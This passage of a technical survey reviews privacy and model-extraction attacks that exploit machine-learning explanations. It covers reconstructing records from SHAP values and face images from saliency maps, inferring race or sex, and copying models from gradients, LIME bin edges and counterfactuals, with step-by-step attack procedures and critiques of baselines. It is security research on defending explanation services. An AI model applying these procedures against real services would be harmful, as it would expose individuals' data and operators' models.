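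### Learning to reverse the explanations of a commercial service

Attackers usually don't know what kind of model a service runs. Luo and colleagues' main attack learns the route from scores back to features by example:

1. Collect records similar to the victim's, such as those of a rival bank's customers.
2. Submit each record to the service and save its explanation.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the record from the explanation.
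4. Obtain the victim's report and run the network on it.

The report might leak, for instance, from a company that analyses explanations for the lender. Limits on queries would not protect a leaked report, so controls on storage and access also matter. Some reports make the attack unnecessary because they include the person's values. IBM's demonstration and the SHAP software both printed these values next to the scores.

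The attack works only if different records tend to get different explanations. The original paper included a theorem to motivate the attack, but its proof contained an error. The revised version instead cites the experiments, in which no two records produced the same explanation.

Luo and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who has no similar records. The attacker submits random applications and recovers one feature at a time. To estimate Nadia's income, the attacker selects the random applications whose income scores are closest to hers and averages their incomes. If those incomes were £50,000, £54,000, £58,000 and £58,000, the estimate would be £55,000. If they ranged from £10,000 to £150,000, the attacker would make no estimate. In the experiments, a feature was skipped when the selected values covered more than 40% of its range.

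The researchers trained their own models on public datasets and deployed them on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. For IBM, they ran its explanation toolkit on their own machine. With 100 queries, the trained network missed by about 10% of a feature's range on average. If incomes ran from zero to £200,000, that would be an error of £20,000. The matching attack missed by about 14% on the features it answered. The share it answered depended on the type of model:

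| Model on Google Cloud | Credit card data, 100 queries | Credit card data, 1,600 queries | Diabetes data, 100 queries | Diabetes data, 1,600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 59% | 80% | 39% | 83% |
| Support-vector machine | 56% | 96% | 38% | 70% |
| Random forest | 45% | 59% | 28% | 45% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 47% | 75% | 32% | 54% |

*Share of features for which the matching attack gave an answer.*

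Luo and colleagues call these figures success rates, but their formula counts every answer, close to the truth or not. A rate of 96% therefore does not mean the attack got 96% of the features right.

Neural networks were the most vulnerable, and the two tree-based models the least. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the trees' more complicated decision boundaries, which leave fewer features with a nearly linear relation to their scores. Influential features also leaked more, as expected from the toy lender example. In the credit card data, the trained network's error was 6% of the range for a feature with a correlation of 0.87 with the model's output, and 28% for one with a correlation of 0.06. There were exceptions, such as another weakly correlated feature with an error of only 11%.

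The share of features the matching attack could estimate also varied somewhat by service. For neural networks trained on bank marketing data, the attack gave estimates for 98% of features on Google, 93% on Microsoft and 88% with IBM's toolkit. For gradient-boosted trees, it gave estimates for 60% on Google and 34% on each of the other two. Google sampled at most 50 orders of the features, while Microsoft and IBM used SHAP's regression method, which has no guaranteed limit on its error.

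These results apply to the services as they were in 2022. A service could leak more or less now if its provider has changed its method or rounds its scores more coarsely. Oksuz and colleagues review four reconstruction studies and describe only this one as testing commercial services.

### Rebuilding an image from a saliency map

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its influence on a model's output. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used such maps to reconstruct photographs of faces. In their main example, a model estimates a person's emotion, as a system for monitoring students or drivers might. The attacker obtains the saliency map and the model's probabilities for six emotions, and wants to reconstruct the face to identify the person.

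The attacker first runs other face images through the model, then trains a network to reconstruct each image from the model's output. Training penalises the squared difference between each reconstructed pixel and the original. When the network received only the probabilities, its reconstructions were poor and looked similar for different people. Squared error encourages this because, if the probabilities indicate only that a face is happy, drawing the average happy face gives the lowest expected error.

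A gradient map adds information about position. For a 128 × 128 image, it contains 16,384 scores, one for each pixel. High scores may follow the edges of the eyes and mouth and so show where those edges lie in the photograph. Someone with wide-set eyes would have a different map from someone with narrow-set eyes, even if the model gave both the same probabilities.

The quality of the reconstruction also depends on how the attacker's network processes the map. The simplest version turns the map into one long list of numbers, which keeps all the scores but leaves the network to learn which were neighbours. Zhao and colleagues got better reconstructions with a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks the map and then builds up the image, both in stages. Shortcuts carry the partly processed map to the matching stage of the rebuilding, so the network can place an edge where the map showed it.

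Extra maps improved the reconstructions further. A service might offer one map for "happy" and another for "sad" to show users why the model preferred one answer, and an attacker can combine them. Developers sometimes inspect the many internal maps from which the explainer Grad-CAM computes its result, and a leak of those would reveal even more.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked a model that gave no explanations. Their attacker trained a surrogate model, computed saliency maps from it, and trained a second network to predict those maps from the target's probabilities. Reconstructions from the predicted maps were better than those from the probabilities alone and nearly as good as those from real explanations.

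The attacker worked out each predicted map from the victim's probabilities, so the map could contain no new information about the victim's face. The improvement must have come from using the probabilities better, which means that the simpler attack had not extracted all the information in them. Comparing the simpler attack with the attack that uses real maps therefore overstates how much explanations leak beyond the probabilities. The attack that uses predicted maps would be a fairer baseline, and the attack that uses real maps beats it by much less.

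### Inferring an attribute the model never saw

An attacker may want only one fact about a person, such as race or sex. An explanation may reveal that attribute even after it is removed from the model's inputs, because other features can act as proxies.

Suppose a lender's model uses weekly working hours and years in the current job, but not sex. Two applicants both score 0.3 below average. In the explanations, hours contribute −0.4 and years in the job +0.1 to the first applicant's score, while hours contribute +0.1 and years in the job −0.4 to the second's. An attacker cannot tell the applicants apart from their predictions, which are identical. But if 70% of applicants with an hours contribution near −0.4 are women, the explanation gives the attacker a reason to guess that the first applicant is a woman.

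In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022), Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to predict race or sex from explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked both when the model used the sensitive attribute and when the developer had removed it from the inputs and the training data. Across four datasets and four types of model, the attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone.

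Giving the classifier both the explanation and the prediction did not consistently help, and sometimes made it less accurate. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful information, so the decline must reflect a weakness in the classifier or its training. The comparison still supports a stronger conclusion than the one for face images, because the explanation alone was a better source than the prediction alone. Hiding or blurring the prediction would therefore not stop the main leak.

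### Comparison with guessing from population averages

An attacker who has never seen Nadia's report can still guess that she earns a typical income. Reconstruction adds to the harm only if it is more accurate than such guesses.

Luo and colleagues compared their trained attack network with an attacker who copies the values of a random person from the population. On census data (Adult), with a neural network on Google Cloud, the random copy missed by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack network missed by 0.077.

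Copying a random person's value is a weak way to guess. If incomes of £20,000, £40,000 and £60,000 were equally common, it would miss by £17,800 on average, while always guessing the median of £40,000 would miss by £13,300. Luo and colleagues don't report the error of a median guess, but it must be at least half the error of copying a random person, because the gap between two people is never more than the sum of their distances from the median. On the census data, the median guess must therefore miss by at least 0.097 on average. The attack's average error was only 0.077, so the explanations did reveal something about individuals.

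The same attack looks ineffective against two other explainers. Its error was 0.188 with LIME and 0.153 with DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing the network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Both errors are below the random copy's 0.193, but if the features followed a bell curve, guessing each feature's median would give a lower error still, about 0.137.

Toma obtained a very different result for LIME. There, success meant naming the right category or coming within a set distance of the right number. Averages over the experiments were:

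| Attacker's records | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 62% |
| 1,600 | 77% | 83% |

How LIME encodes the features may explain part of the disagreement. For the toy lender, LIME fitted to the raw values gives every applicant the same weights, which reveal nothing about any of them. In Toma's worked example, LIME first recodes each category as "same as this person's" or "different". The weight then measures the effect of having this person's category, so it can reveal which category that is. Luo and colleagues' result is therefore not good evidence that LIME protects the people whose predictions it explains.

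Success rates can also mislead when most values are the same. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, tried to recover which of 500 common words appeared in a film review. Most reviews contain few of them, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Adding noise to the explanations raised the attack's success rate. They suggest that the attack failed to learn from the noisy explanations and answered "absent" more often. In one of their examples, the AUC, which that strategy doesn't inflate, fell from 0.72 without noise to 0.57 with it.

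Attacks that infer race or sex should also be compared with always guessing the largest group, because an attack that beats an attacker who sees only predictions may still do no better than that guess. Yet, as with membership inference, accuracy can hide real harm. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 applicants belong to a majority group and 150 to a minority. Always guessing the majority is right 85% of the time but identifies no one in the minority. An attack that correctly labels 765 of the majority and 105 of the minority exposes 70% of the minority applicants, although its overall accuracy is 87%, only two percentage points higher.

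## Copying a model from gradients and feature scores

A company that sells access to a model usually wants to stop its customers from building a copy. Explanations can make copying much easier, because a customer may learn as much about the model from one answer with an explanation as from hundreds without one.

### Why one gradient can replace many labels

A linear model has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. One gradient query returns w, as with the toy lender, and one score then gives b. The lender's applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments scores −0.3, so the attacker solves 0.02 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 + b = −0.3 and gets b = 0.1. With scores alone, the attacker would need one query for each unknown, which means three for the lender's model and 785 for a model with 784 inputs.

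A decision alone reveals much less. For applicants with two missed payments, the answer changes from "refused" to "approved" at £45,000. To find that point to the nearest £1,000 in a range from zero to £200,000, an attacker who halves the range each time needs about eight applications, which together give only one point on the boundary.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the idea to a neural network with one hidden layer:

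f(x) = Σ_i w_i × max(A_i·x, 0)

The network has d inputs and h hidden units. Unit i is off and contributes nothing when A_i·x is negative. When it is on, it adds w_i × A_i to the gradient. The gradient therefore stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps by that unit's contribution.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2 × max(x₁, 0) − 3 × max(x₂, 0)

An attacker moves along a straight line from (−1, 3) through (1, 1) to (3, −1). The gradients at these points are (0, −3), (2, −3) and (2, 0). The gradient jumps first by (2, 0) and then by (0, 3), which gives the weights of both units except for their signs. The jumps don't reveal the signs because a unit switching on can cause the same jump as an opposite unit switching off. To find the signs, the attacker asks for the network's ordinary output at 2h more points and solves a set of linear equations.

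In a real attack, the line is random, and the attacker finds each jump by repeatedly halving an interval whose ends have different gradients. This takes on the order of h log h queries in total. The log h factor is there because more units put the jumps closer together, which requires a finer search.

The number of inputs doesn't affect this count, since each gradient contains one number for each of the d inputs, while an ordinary answer contains only one number in total. The network has dh + h parameters, so an attacker without gradients needs on the order of dh answers. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 78,500 parameters to find, while h log₂ h is about 660 (the true number of gradient queries is a constant multiple of this). The ordinary answers in this comparison are exact numerical outputs, and a service that returned only a decision would reveal less per query.

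The proof assumes exact gradients, a single hidden layer and hidden units whose directions are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than inputs. An attacker without access to explanations can estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly and comparing the outputs. Milli and colleagues prove that their method still works this way, but it needs about d times as many queries.

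### How much gradients saved in experiments

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a surrogate to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, and compared it with a surrogate trained on outputs alone. The attacker had 10,000 images of the same kind as the target's training data, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Target model | Data | Reduction in queries from gradients |
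|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | About 1,000-fold |
| Two layers | MNIST | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | At least 100-fold |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 (deep networks) | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. Each gradient contains at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. The attacker makes fewer requests but still receives a lot of data, which a limit on the number of requests would not account for.

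Gradients reduced the number of queries much less for the two deep networks, so the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to larger models. The reduction also depended on the surrogate, and was tenfold when a VGG11 surrogate copied ResNet-18 but very small when a ResNet-18 surrogate copied VGG11.

Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise instead. On MNIST, 10 gradient queries then produced a surrogate with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 label queries produced one with 71%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate for the small convolutional network reached 50% with 10 gradient queries and 11% with 10,000 label queries, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

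Other image explanations have given smaller gains. Oksuz and colleagues describe DTMEA, an attack that trains a surrogate on both predictions and feature-importance maps, and consider it one of the cleaner tests of what explanations add. Adding the maps raised the surrogate's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

### Copying an image model without any images

The results with random noise suggest that gradients could replace the attacker's data. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) uses this idea in an attack that trains two networks, a generator and a surrogate, against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and the surrogate learns to give the target's answers on those images. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new disagreements.

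To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how changing each pixel would affect the disagreement between the target and the surrogate. Suppose the target gives an image a 50% chance of being a cat and the surrogate gives it 80%. If brightening one pixel slightly would raise the target's probability by one point and the surrogate's by three, the gap would widen by two points, so the generator should make that pixel brighter. The attacker can compute the surrogate's change because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, but can't compute the target's change this way. A released gradient provides the target's change for every pixel at once. Earlier attacks without data had to estimate it by altering the image and querying the target again.

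MEGEX produced a surrogate with 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20 million queries. An earlier attack that used no explanations reached 80.6%. Oksuz and colleagues, citing a later version of the paper, report that MEGEX reached 81.13% after 2.5 million queries, while the earlier attack needed 20 million to reach that accuracy.

The eightfold saving may be an overestimate, because the earlier attack did worse in this comparison than in its original paper, which reported 88.1% accuracy. MEGEX's final accuracy was higher than even that figure, so the gradients probably did help. But a service might well notice 2.5 million queries. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, gradients gave no advantage.

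### When smoothed gradients stop helping

Services often process gradients before showing them to users, for example by using SmoothGrad to average them over noisy copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to their attack. In a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) found that it could ruin their own attack.

On CIFAR-10, raw gradients still produced an accurate surrogate. With SmoothGrad, the surrogate reached only about 40% accuracy using one or ten noisy copies, and about 60% using 25. The earlier attack had reached 80.6% without explanations, so an attacker would do better to ignore the smoothed gradients and estimate raw ones.

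More smoothing helped the attacker here. Miura and colleagues suggest that a gradient taken at one noisy copy of the input is measured at the wrong point, and that averaging over more copies reduces this error. An operator who smooths explanations to improve them for users could therefore also make the model easier to copy.

The two attacks probably react differently because they use gradients for different purposes. Milli and colleagues' surrogate learns from real images and uses the gradients as extra information about them. MEGEX's generator has to follow the gradients to find useful images, so errors in the gradients also spoil the training data.

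The difficulty of the task mattered too. SmoothGrad's gradients worked well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On SVHN every method worked, including one with an untrained generator, so success there is little evidence that the explanations helped.

Miura and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the input and multiplies the result by the input. Their attack failed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but this is weak evidence that the method is safe. The attack tries to recover the raw gradient by comparing the explanations of an image and a slightly brighter copy, using the formula

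(IG((1 + α)x) − IG(x)) / α

For a linear model with an income weight of 0.02, an income of 30 and α = 0.1, this gives (0.66 − 0.60)/0.1 = 0.6. That is the weight multiplied by the income, so the attacker must still divide by 30 to get the weight, 0.02. The paper leaves out this division, so an attack that includes it might do better.

### Using feature scores to choose the next query

LIME and SHAP don't give the attacker a gradient to train on, but their scores can suggest which inputs to try. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, attacked simple classifiers for tables of data, such as decision trees and logistic regression, in this way:

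1. Start with a few realistic records from each class.
2. Query one of them and note the features with the highest scores, typically the top three.
3. Make new records by changing one of those features at a time.
4. Query the new records and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Train a surrogate on all the answers.

LIME also helps the attacker decide how far to change a feature. By default, it sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins, and its explanation shows the edges of the bin that contains the person's value. Suppose the toy lender's edges for income are £25,000, £38,000 and £55,000. The applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments is in the second bin, so the attacker next tries £39,000, just above its upper edge, and the lender refuses again. The new explanation shows the edge at £55,000, so the attacker tries £56,000, which the lender approves. The attacker has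 crossed the boundary at £45,000 in two steps, rather than the 15 needed when raising income by £1,000 at a time.

The bin edges are not decision boundaries. They only help the attacker cover the range quickly.

AUTOLYCUS needed only 100 queries to build a close copy of a logistic regression model trained on breast-cancer data. It is less clear how much it improves on older attacks, because the paper took their query counts from earlier publications and did not rerun the attacks.

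The attack failed on images, which Oksuz and colleagues attribute to LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels being too uninformative. Changing one pixel rarely turns one digit into another, unlike changing a person's income, which is often enough to change a loan decision. Complex decision trees were also harder to copy, because the attacker needed more varied starting records to reach all their branches.

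### Separating the explanation from the rest of the attack

AUTOLYCUS combines a way of exploring inputs with two pieces of information from explanations: the ranking of features and, with LIME, the bin edges. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each piece separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model.

They first replaced the ranking with a random choice of features. On average, this made almost no difference. Agreement was 0.16 percentage points higher with random features than with SHAP's ranking, and 0.64 points higher than with LIME's. The ranking helped in some cases. SHAP's ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms, but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression on the same data.

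The bin edges were more useful, raising agreement by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 points for logistic regression on a crop dataset. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of the data that the operator gives the explainer, and they don't depend on the model. An attacker with similar data can calculate them without asking for an explanation.

Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. Edges from the attacker's own data worked slightly better than the service's, by 0.7 points on average. The attacker needed very little data. On the crop dataset, one record from each of the 17 classes gave logistic regression a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 from the service's edges. This may also explain why adding noise to LIME's boundaries had not stopped AUTOLYCUS.

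The researchers then built their own attack, CUTPURSE, which doesn't request explanations. It calculates its own bin edges, generates more varied inputs, and finds the decision boundary by searching between pairs of records with different predictions.

| Attack | Average of 30 combinations | Crop data, logistic regression | Nursery data, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 68.8% | 38.9% | 69.0% |
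| Service's ranking, no edges | 69.6% | 39.5% | 80.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS (service's ranking and edges) | 76.3% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | 76.8% | 82.3% | 76.5% |
| CUTPURSE | 80.1% | 91.6% | 71.0% |

*Agreement between surrogate and target, with LIME as the explainer.*

In these results, the marginal leakage depends heavily on the attack chosen for comparison. Explanations appear to add 7.5 points over the first attack in the table, but on average they add nothing over an attack that calculates the edges independently. An operator who removed the edges from its explanations would stop the published attack from using them, but would not stop an attacker with a little data.

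The nursery results are an exception. All the features in that dataset are categories, so numerical edges have no real meaning, and the service's ranking alone raised agreement by 11.5 points. CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on this dataset. The service's edges also helped more when the attacker's data was incomplete. Attackers with records from only about a third of the classes gained 5.4 points more from the service's edges than from their own.

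The study covers default LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and assumes that the attacker sees probabilities and knows what type of model to train. Because AUTOLYCUS uses only the order of the SHAP values, the study doesn't show that the values are harmless. Their sizes can reveal a linear model's weights in two queries, as in the toy lender example. Gradients describe the model itself, and an attacker cannot work them out from background data. Counterfactuals also describe the model, because they reveal points at or near its decision boundary.

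### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a competitor can train a smaller model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek did this with its own model in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The smaller models improved substantially at mathematics and programming.

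When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, it hid their full reasoning and showed users a summary instead. It gave competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning removes some training material, but competitors can still train on the answers and summaries. DeepSeek's results show that copying works when the training data includes reasoning, but they don't measure how much the reasoning helps. Measuring that would require training two copies on the same questions and answers and including the reasoning in the training data for only one. Oksuz and colleagues found little research on attacks that use explanations from language models.

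## Copying a model from counterfactual explanations

The smallest change that alters a decision moves the applicant to the model's decision boundary or just past it. If the model is linear, a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary.

Take a model that approves anyone for whom 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is at least 0. An applicant at (1, 1) scores −3, a refusal. The shortest route to approval runs at right angles to the boundary and ends at (1.36, 1.48), where the score is exactly 0. The attacker can then work backwards:

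1. Subtract the query from the counterfactual. The difference, (0.36, 0.48), has the same direction as the weights (3, 4).
2. Use the counterfactual to find the constant: 0.36 × 1.36 + 0.48 × 1.48 = 1.2.
3. Write the boundary as 0.36x₁ + 0.48x₂ = 1.2. Dividing by 0.12 gives 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10.

The attacker cannot tell whether the original weights were (3, 4) or (6, 8), but both versions make the same decisions. The same method works for any number of features. Without counterfactuals, the attacker would need to find one boundary point per feature. Each point took about eight applications with the toy lender, so a model with ten features would take roughly 80, and the copy would only be approximate.

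### Training a copy on pairs

Most models have more complicated boundaries, so attackers usually train a surrogate instead. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, did this in the simplest way. They sent records to a neural network, collected a counterfactual for each, and trained the surrogate on both, with opposite labels. On the Adult census data, agreement depended on how well the attacker could imitate real records:

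| What the attacker has | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the same population | 89% | 94–95% |
| The distribution of each feature separately | 86% | 93–94% |
| Only the range of each feature | 82% | 84–86% |

A surrogate trained on 8,059 ordinary decisions, without counterfactuals, reached only 81%. This baseline was probably defective, which would make the counterfactuals look more valuable than they are. Its accuracy on the true labels was 76%, and a model that predicted $50,000 or less for everyone would have done just as well, because about 76% of people in the Adult data earn that amount or less. The baseline for credit card defaults had the same problem.

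Counterfactuals avoid this failure because every refusal comes with a matching approval, which balances the training data. An attacker could also balance the data without explanations, for example by giving the rarer class more weight. The comparison therefore overstates how much additional leakage the explanations cause.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) offers a fairer comparison because its datasets had classes of roughly equal size. Attacks that used counterfactuals still beat attacks that used only predictions when the attacker made few queries, but the gap narrowed as queries increased.

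### Correcting the boundary shift

Training on pairs tends to put the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker applies to the toy lender with an income of £10,000 and two missed payments. The lender's tool changes only income and suggests £46,000, slightly past the true boundary at £45,000. A surrogate that separates the two points with as much room as possible puts its boundary halfway between them, at £28,000. It then wrongly approves applicants with two missed payments and incomes between £28,000 and £45,000. Wang and colleagues call this a decision boundary shift, and it happens because the counterfactual is close to the true boundary while the original query may be far from it.

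In DualCF, an attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker requests a counterfactual and then the counterfactual of that result. Given £46,000, the tool might return £44,000, which would be refused, so the halfway point is £45,000. For a linear model, Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair reveals the exact boundary, provided the tool goes equally far past it in both directions. For other models they rely on experiments. Across five datasets, DualCF and a variant that also trained on the original queries produced the copies that agreed most with the target model when queries were few.

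DualCF works only if the service explains approvals as well as refusals. A lender has more reason to advise people it has refused, though Wang and colleagues suggest that approved applicants might want to know what to avoid.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, correct the shift using explanations of refusals alone. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's probability of approval for each counterfactual towards 100%, which moves the boundary away from it. Their attack stops pushing once the probability reaches 50%. In the example, training still pushes the refused application at £10,000 towards 0%, so the boundary settles close to £46,000. With 400 queries, this raised agreement on all four datasets:

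| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training that stops at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 92% | 96% |
| Credit card defaults | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% |

Both attacks used counterfactuals, so the differences measure how much the better training method helped, not how much the explanations added to the leakage. Explaining approvals as well as refusals helped the attacker further. On HELOC with 100 queries, agreement was 90% when only refusals were explained and 98% when both decisions were, although the second attacker also had more points to train on.

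### How many queries a curved boundary takes

The right angle in the linear example also appears with any smooth boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta prove this by drawing a circle around the query that passes through its closest counterfactual. No part of the boundary can lie inside the circle, because a closer counterfactual would then exist. The boundary therefore touches the circle without crossing it, at right angles to the line from the query to the counterfactual. Each exact counterfactual gives the attacker a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. It also reveals that everyone inside the circle gets the same decision as the query.

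If the approved region is convex, meaning it has no dents, the attacker can enclose it with flat surfaces, much as straight fences can enclose a round field. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected disagreement then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d − 1))

where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of features. With three features, halving the error takes twice as many queries. With 11 features, it takes 32 times as many. The error fell faster than this in their experiments.

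Neural networks rarely have convex approved regions. Many of them do have boundaries made of flat pieces, so Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. The attacker then needs one closest counterfactual in each of the k cells that the boundary crosses. With n random queries, the chance of getting them all is at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

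where v is the share of the input space whose counterfactuals land in the cell that is hardest to hit. If k is 100 and v is 0.5%, the guaranteed chance is 33% after 1,000 queries and over 99% after 2,000.

Real models could have far more cells. If a model has ten features and each cell spans a tenth of each feature's range, a boundary with an area of 1 would cross at least 700 million cells, and the attacker would need at least one query for each. But a useful copy can take far fewer queries than an exact one. Surrogates for a ten-feature HELOC model reached 96% agreement with only 200 queries.

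Dissanayake and Dutta also found that models were easier to copy when their output changed more gradually with the input. They produced these smoother models with regularisation, a common way to limit overfitting. Regularisation helps protect training records, but it may also make the model easier to copy.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Its closest counterfactual changes a feature just far enough to cross a threshold, so it reveals where that threshold is. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, turn this into an attack that recovers the entire decision rule:

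1. Query the centre of the input space and ask for the closest counterfactual.
2. Split the space in two at the value that changed.
3. Do the same in each part, asking only for counterfactuals inside that part.
4. If a part contains no counterfactual, give all of it the same label.

In their example, both features run from 0 to 1. The centre, (0.5, 0.5), has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold of 0.4 on the second feature. In the region above that threshold, the next counterfactual reveals a threshold of 0.7 on the first feature. Once the attack has searched every region, the copy gives the same answer as the target on every input.

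The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because their boundaries consist of the same kind of thresholds. On COMPAS, Khouna and colleagues copied forests of up to 9,151 nodes exactly, using 74 to 148 queries on average. Surrogates trained with 3,000 queries agreed with the forests on 98% to 100% of test records, but the attacker had no proof that they matched everywhere.

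These numbers are low partly because this version of COMPAS had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so there were few combinations to distinguish. In the worst case, each added feature multiplies the number of queries. Copying a model with ten thresholds on each of two features could take 241 queries, and copying one with ten on each of five features could take 322,101.

### Other distance measures and safety margins

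One counterfactual was enough for the linear model above because the tool minimised straight-line distance. A tool could instead minimise the total size of the changes, which tends to produce simpler advice. From (1, 1), it would raise x₂ to 1.75 and leave x₁ alone. The attacker would learn that x₂ has the larger weight, but not how much larger.

This only slightly delays the attacker. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) that p + 1 counterfactuals are generally enough to extract a linear model with p features under such a measure. For a model with ten features, the attacker would need 11 queries instead of one. Sometimes fewer are enough. In the example, a second query at (0, 1) returns (0, 2.5), and the two counterfactuals determine the line.

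Otto and colleagues also study robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin so that small deviations from the advice don't lead to another refusal. With a margin of 0.1, the counterfactual for (1, 1) moves from (1.36, 1.48) to (1.42, 1.56). It lies in the same direction from the query, so an attacker who knows the margin can move 0.1 back toward the query to recover the boundary.

Otto and colleagues conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy, because the attacker must also ask for the ordinary decision on each query. This adds little protection in practice, since people who receive advice on getting approved normally know they were refused. Keeping the margin secret might not help either, because the attacker could use DualCF's halfway point if the service also explained approvals with the same margin.

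### Whether real recourse tools meet the assumptions

The mathematical results depend on strong assumptions about the counterfactuals:

| Result | Target model | What the service must return | Counterfactuals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear | Points equally far past the boundary on each side | Two |
| Dissanayake and Dutta, convex case | Smooth boundary, convex approved region | The closest point by straight-line distance | No fixed number; the error shrinks as more arrive |
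| Dissanayake and Dutta, flat pieces | Neural network with a boundary made of flat pieces | The closest point by straight-line distance | At least one per cell |
| Khouna and colleagues | Trees and forests | The closest point in any region the attacker names, or proof that none exists | Depends on the thresholds; can grow very quickly with the number of features |
| Otto and colleagues | Linear | The exact closest point, with no restrictions on the features | One, or p + 1, depending on the distance measure |

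Practical tools often don't meet these conditions. Many use approximate searches that return a nearby counterfactual but not necessarily the closest one. Rounding can also introduce errors. If the service rounded (1.36, 1.48) to (1.4, 1.5), the attacker would infer weights in the ratio 4:5 instead of 3:4.

Some features also can't take the exact value that would put an applicant on the boundary. An applicant to the toy lender with £30,000 and two missed payments would reach the boundary at 1.4 missed payments. The nearest possible counterfactual is one missed payment, which scores 0.2 and shows only that the boundary lies between one and two. Tools may also leave features such as age unchanged.

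The attack on trees needs a service that can prove a region contains no counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, an exact solver that can do this. An approximate search can't, because it may miss a counterfactual that exists. In all the experiments above, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, not a lender's live service.

Attacks that train surrogates can use approximate counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues used DiCE, an open-source tool with an approximate search, as did Wang and colleagues. Khouna and colleagues found that DiCE's counterfactuals often produced better surrogates than the exact closest ones, probably because they were more varied. An operator who returns less precise counterfactuals may therefore block the exact attacks but make surrogate training easier.

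### Why better advice can help the attacker

Applicants benefit from having several options, since someone who can't raise their income to £45,000 may be able to clear a missed payment instead. For the attacker, each option is another labelled point, often near a different part of the boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues found that agreement rose when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. Some of that gain would come simply from having more training data.

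Realistic advice is more useful to applicants, who can't act on a suggestion to have 1.4 missed payments, but it also gives the attacker examples that resemble the people the copy will be used on. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that copies can only improve as explanations become more realistic.

Dissanayake and Dutta's results on HELOC only partly support this. They tested two ways of producing realistic counterfactuals, with 200 queries each. When the service returned the most similar accepted record, agreement was 96%, the same as with the closest possible counterfactual. When it used C-CHVAE, which generates counterfactuals with a model of the data, agreement was 82%. Both methods often placed counterfactuals well inside the approved region, so distance from the boundary alone doesn't explain the difference.

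Both methods carry other privacy risks. Returning the most similar accepted record can give one applicant another person's data. C-CHVAE made copying harder here, but Oksuz and colleagues report that the strongest of the counterfactual-distance membership attacks on HELOC described earlier used counterfactuals generated by C-CHVAE.

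## Recovering hidden links from feature explanations

An explanation of a graph neural network's (GNN's) output can reveal who is linked to whom even if it includes no nodes or edges. Olatunji and Funke imagine a company whose product department sends its users' features and labels to the marketing department. Marketing trains a GNN on this data and its own private record of who interacts with whom. It then offers the model as a service that returns a prediction for each user and a score for each of that user's features.

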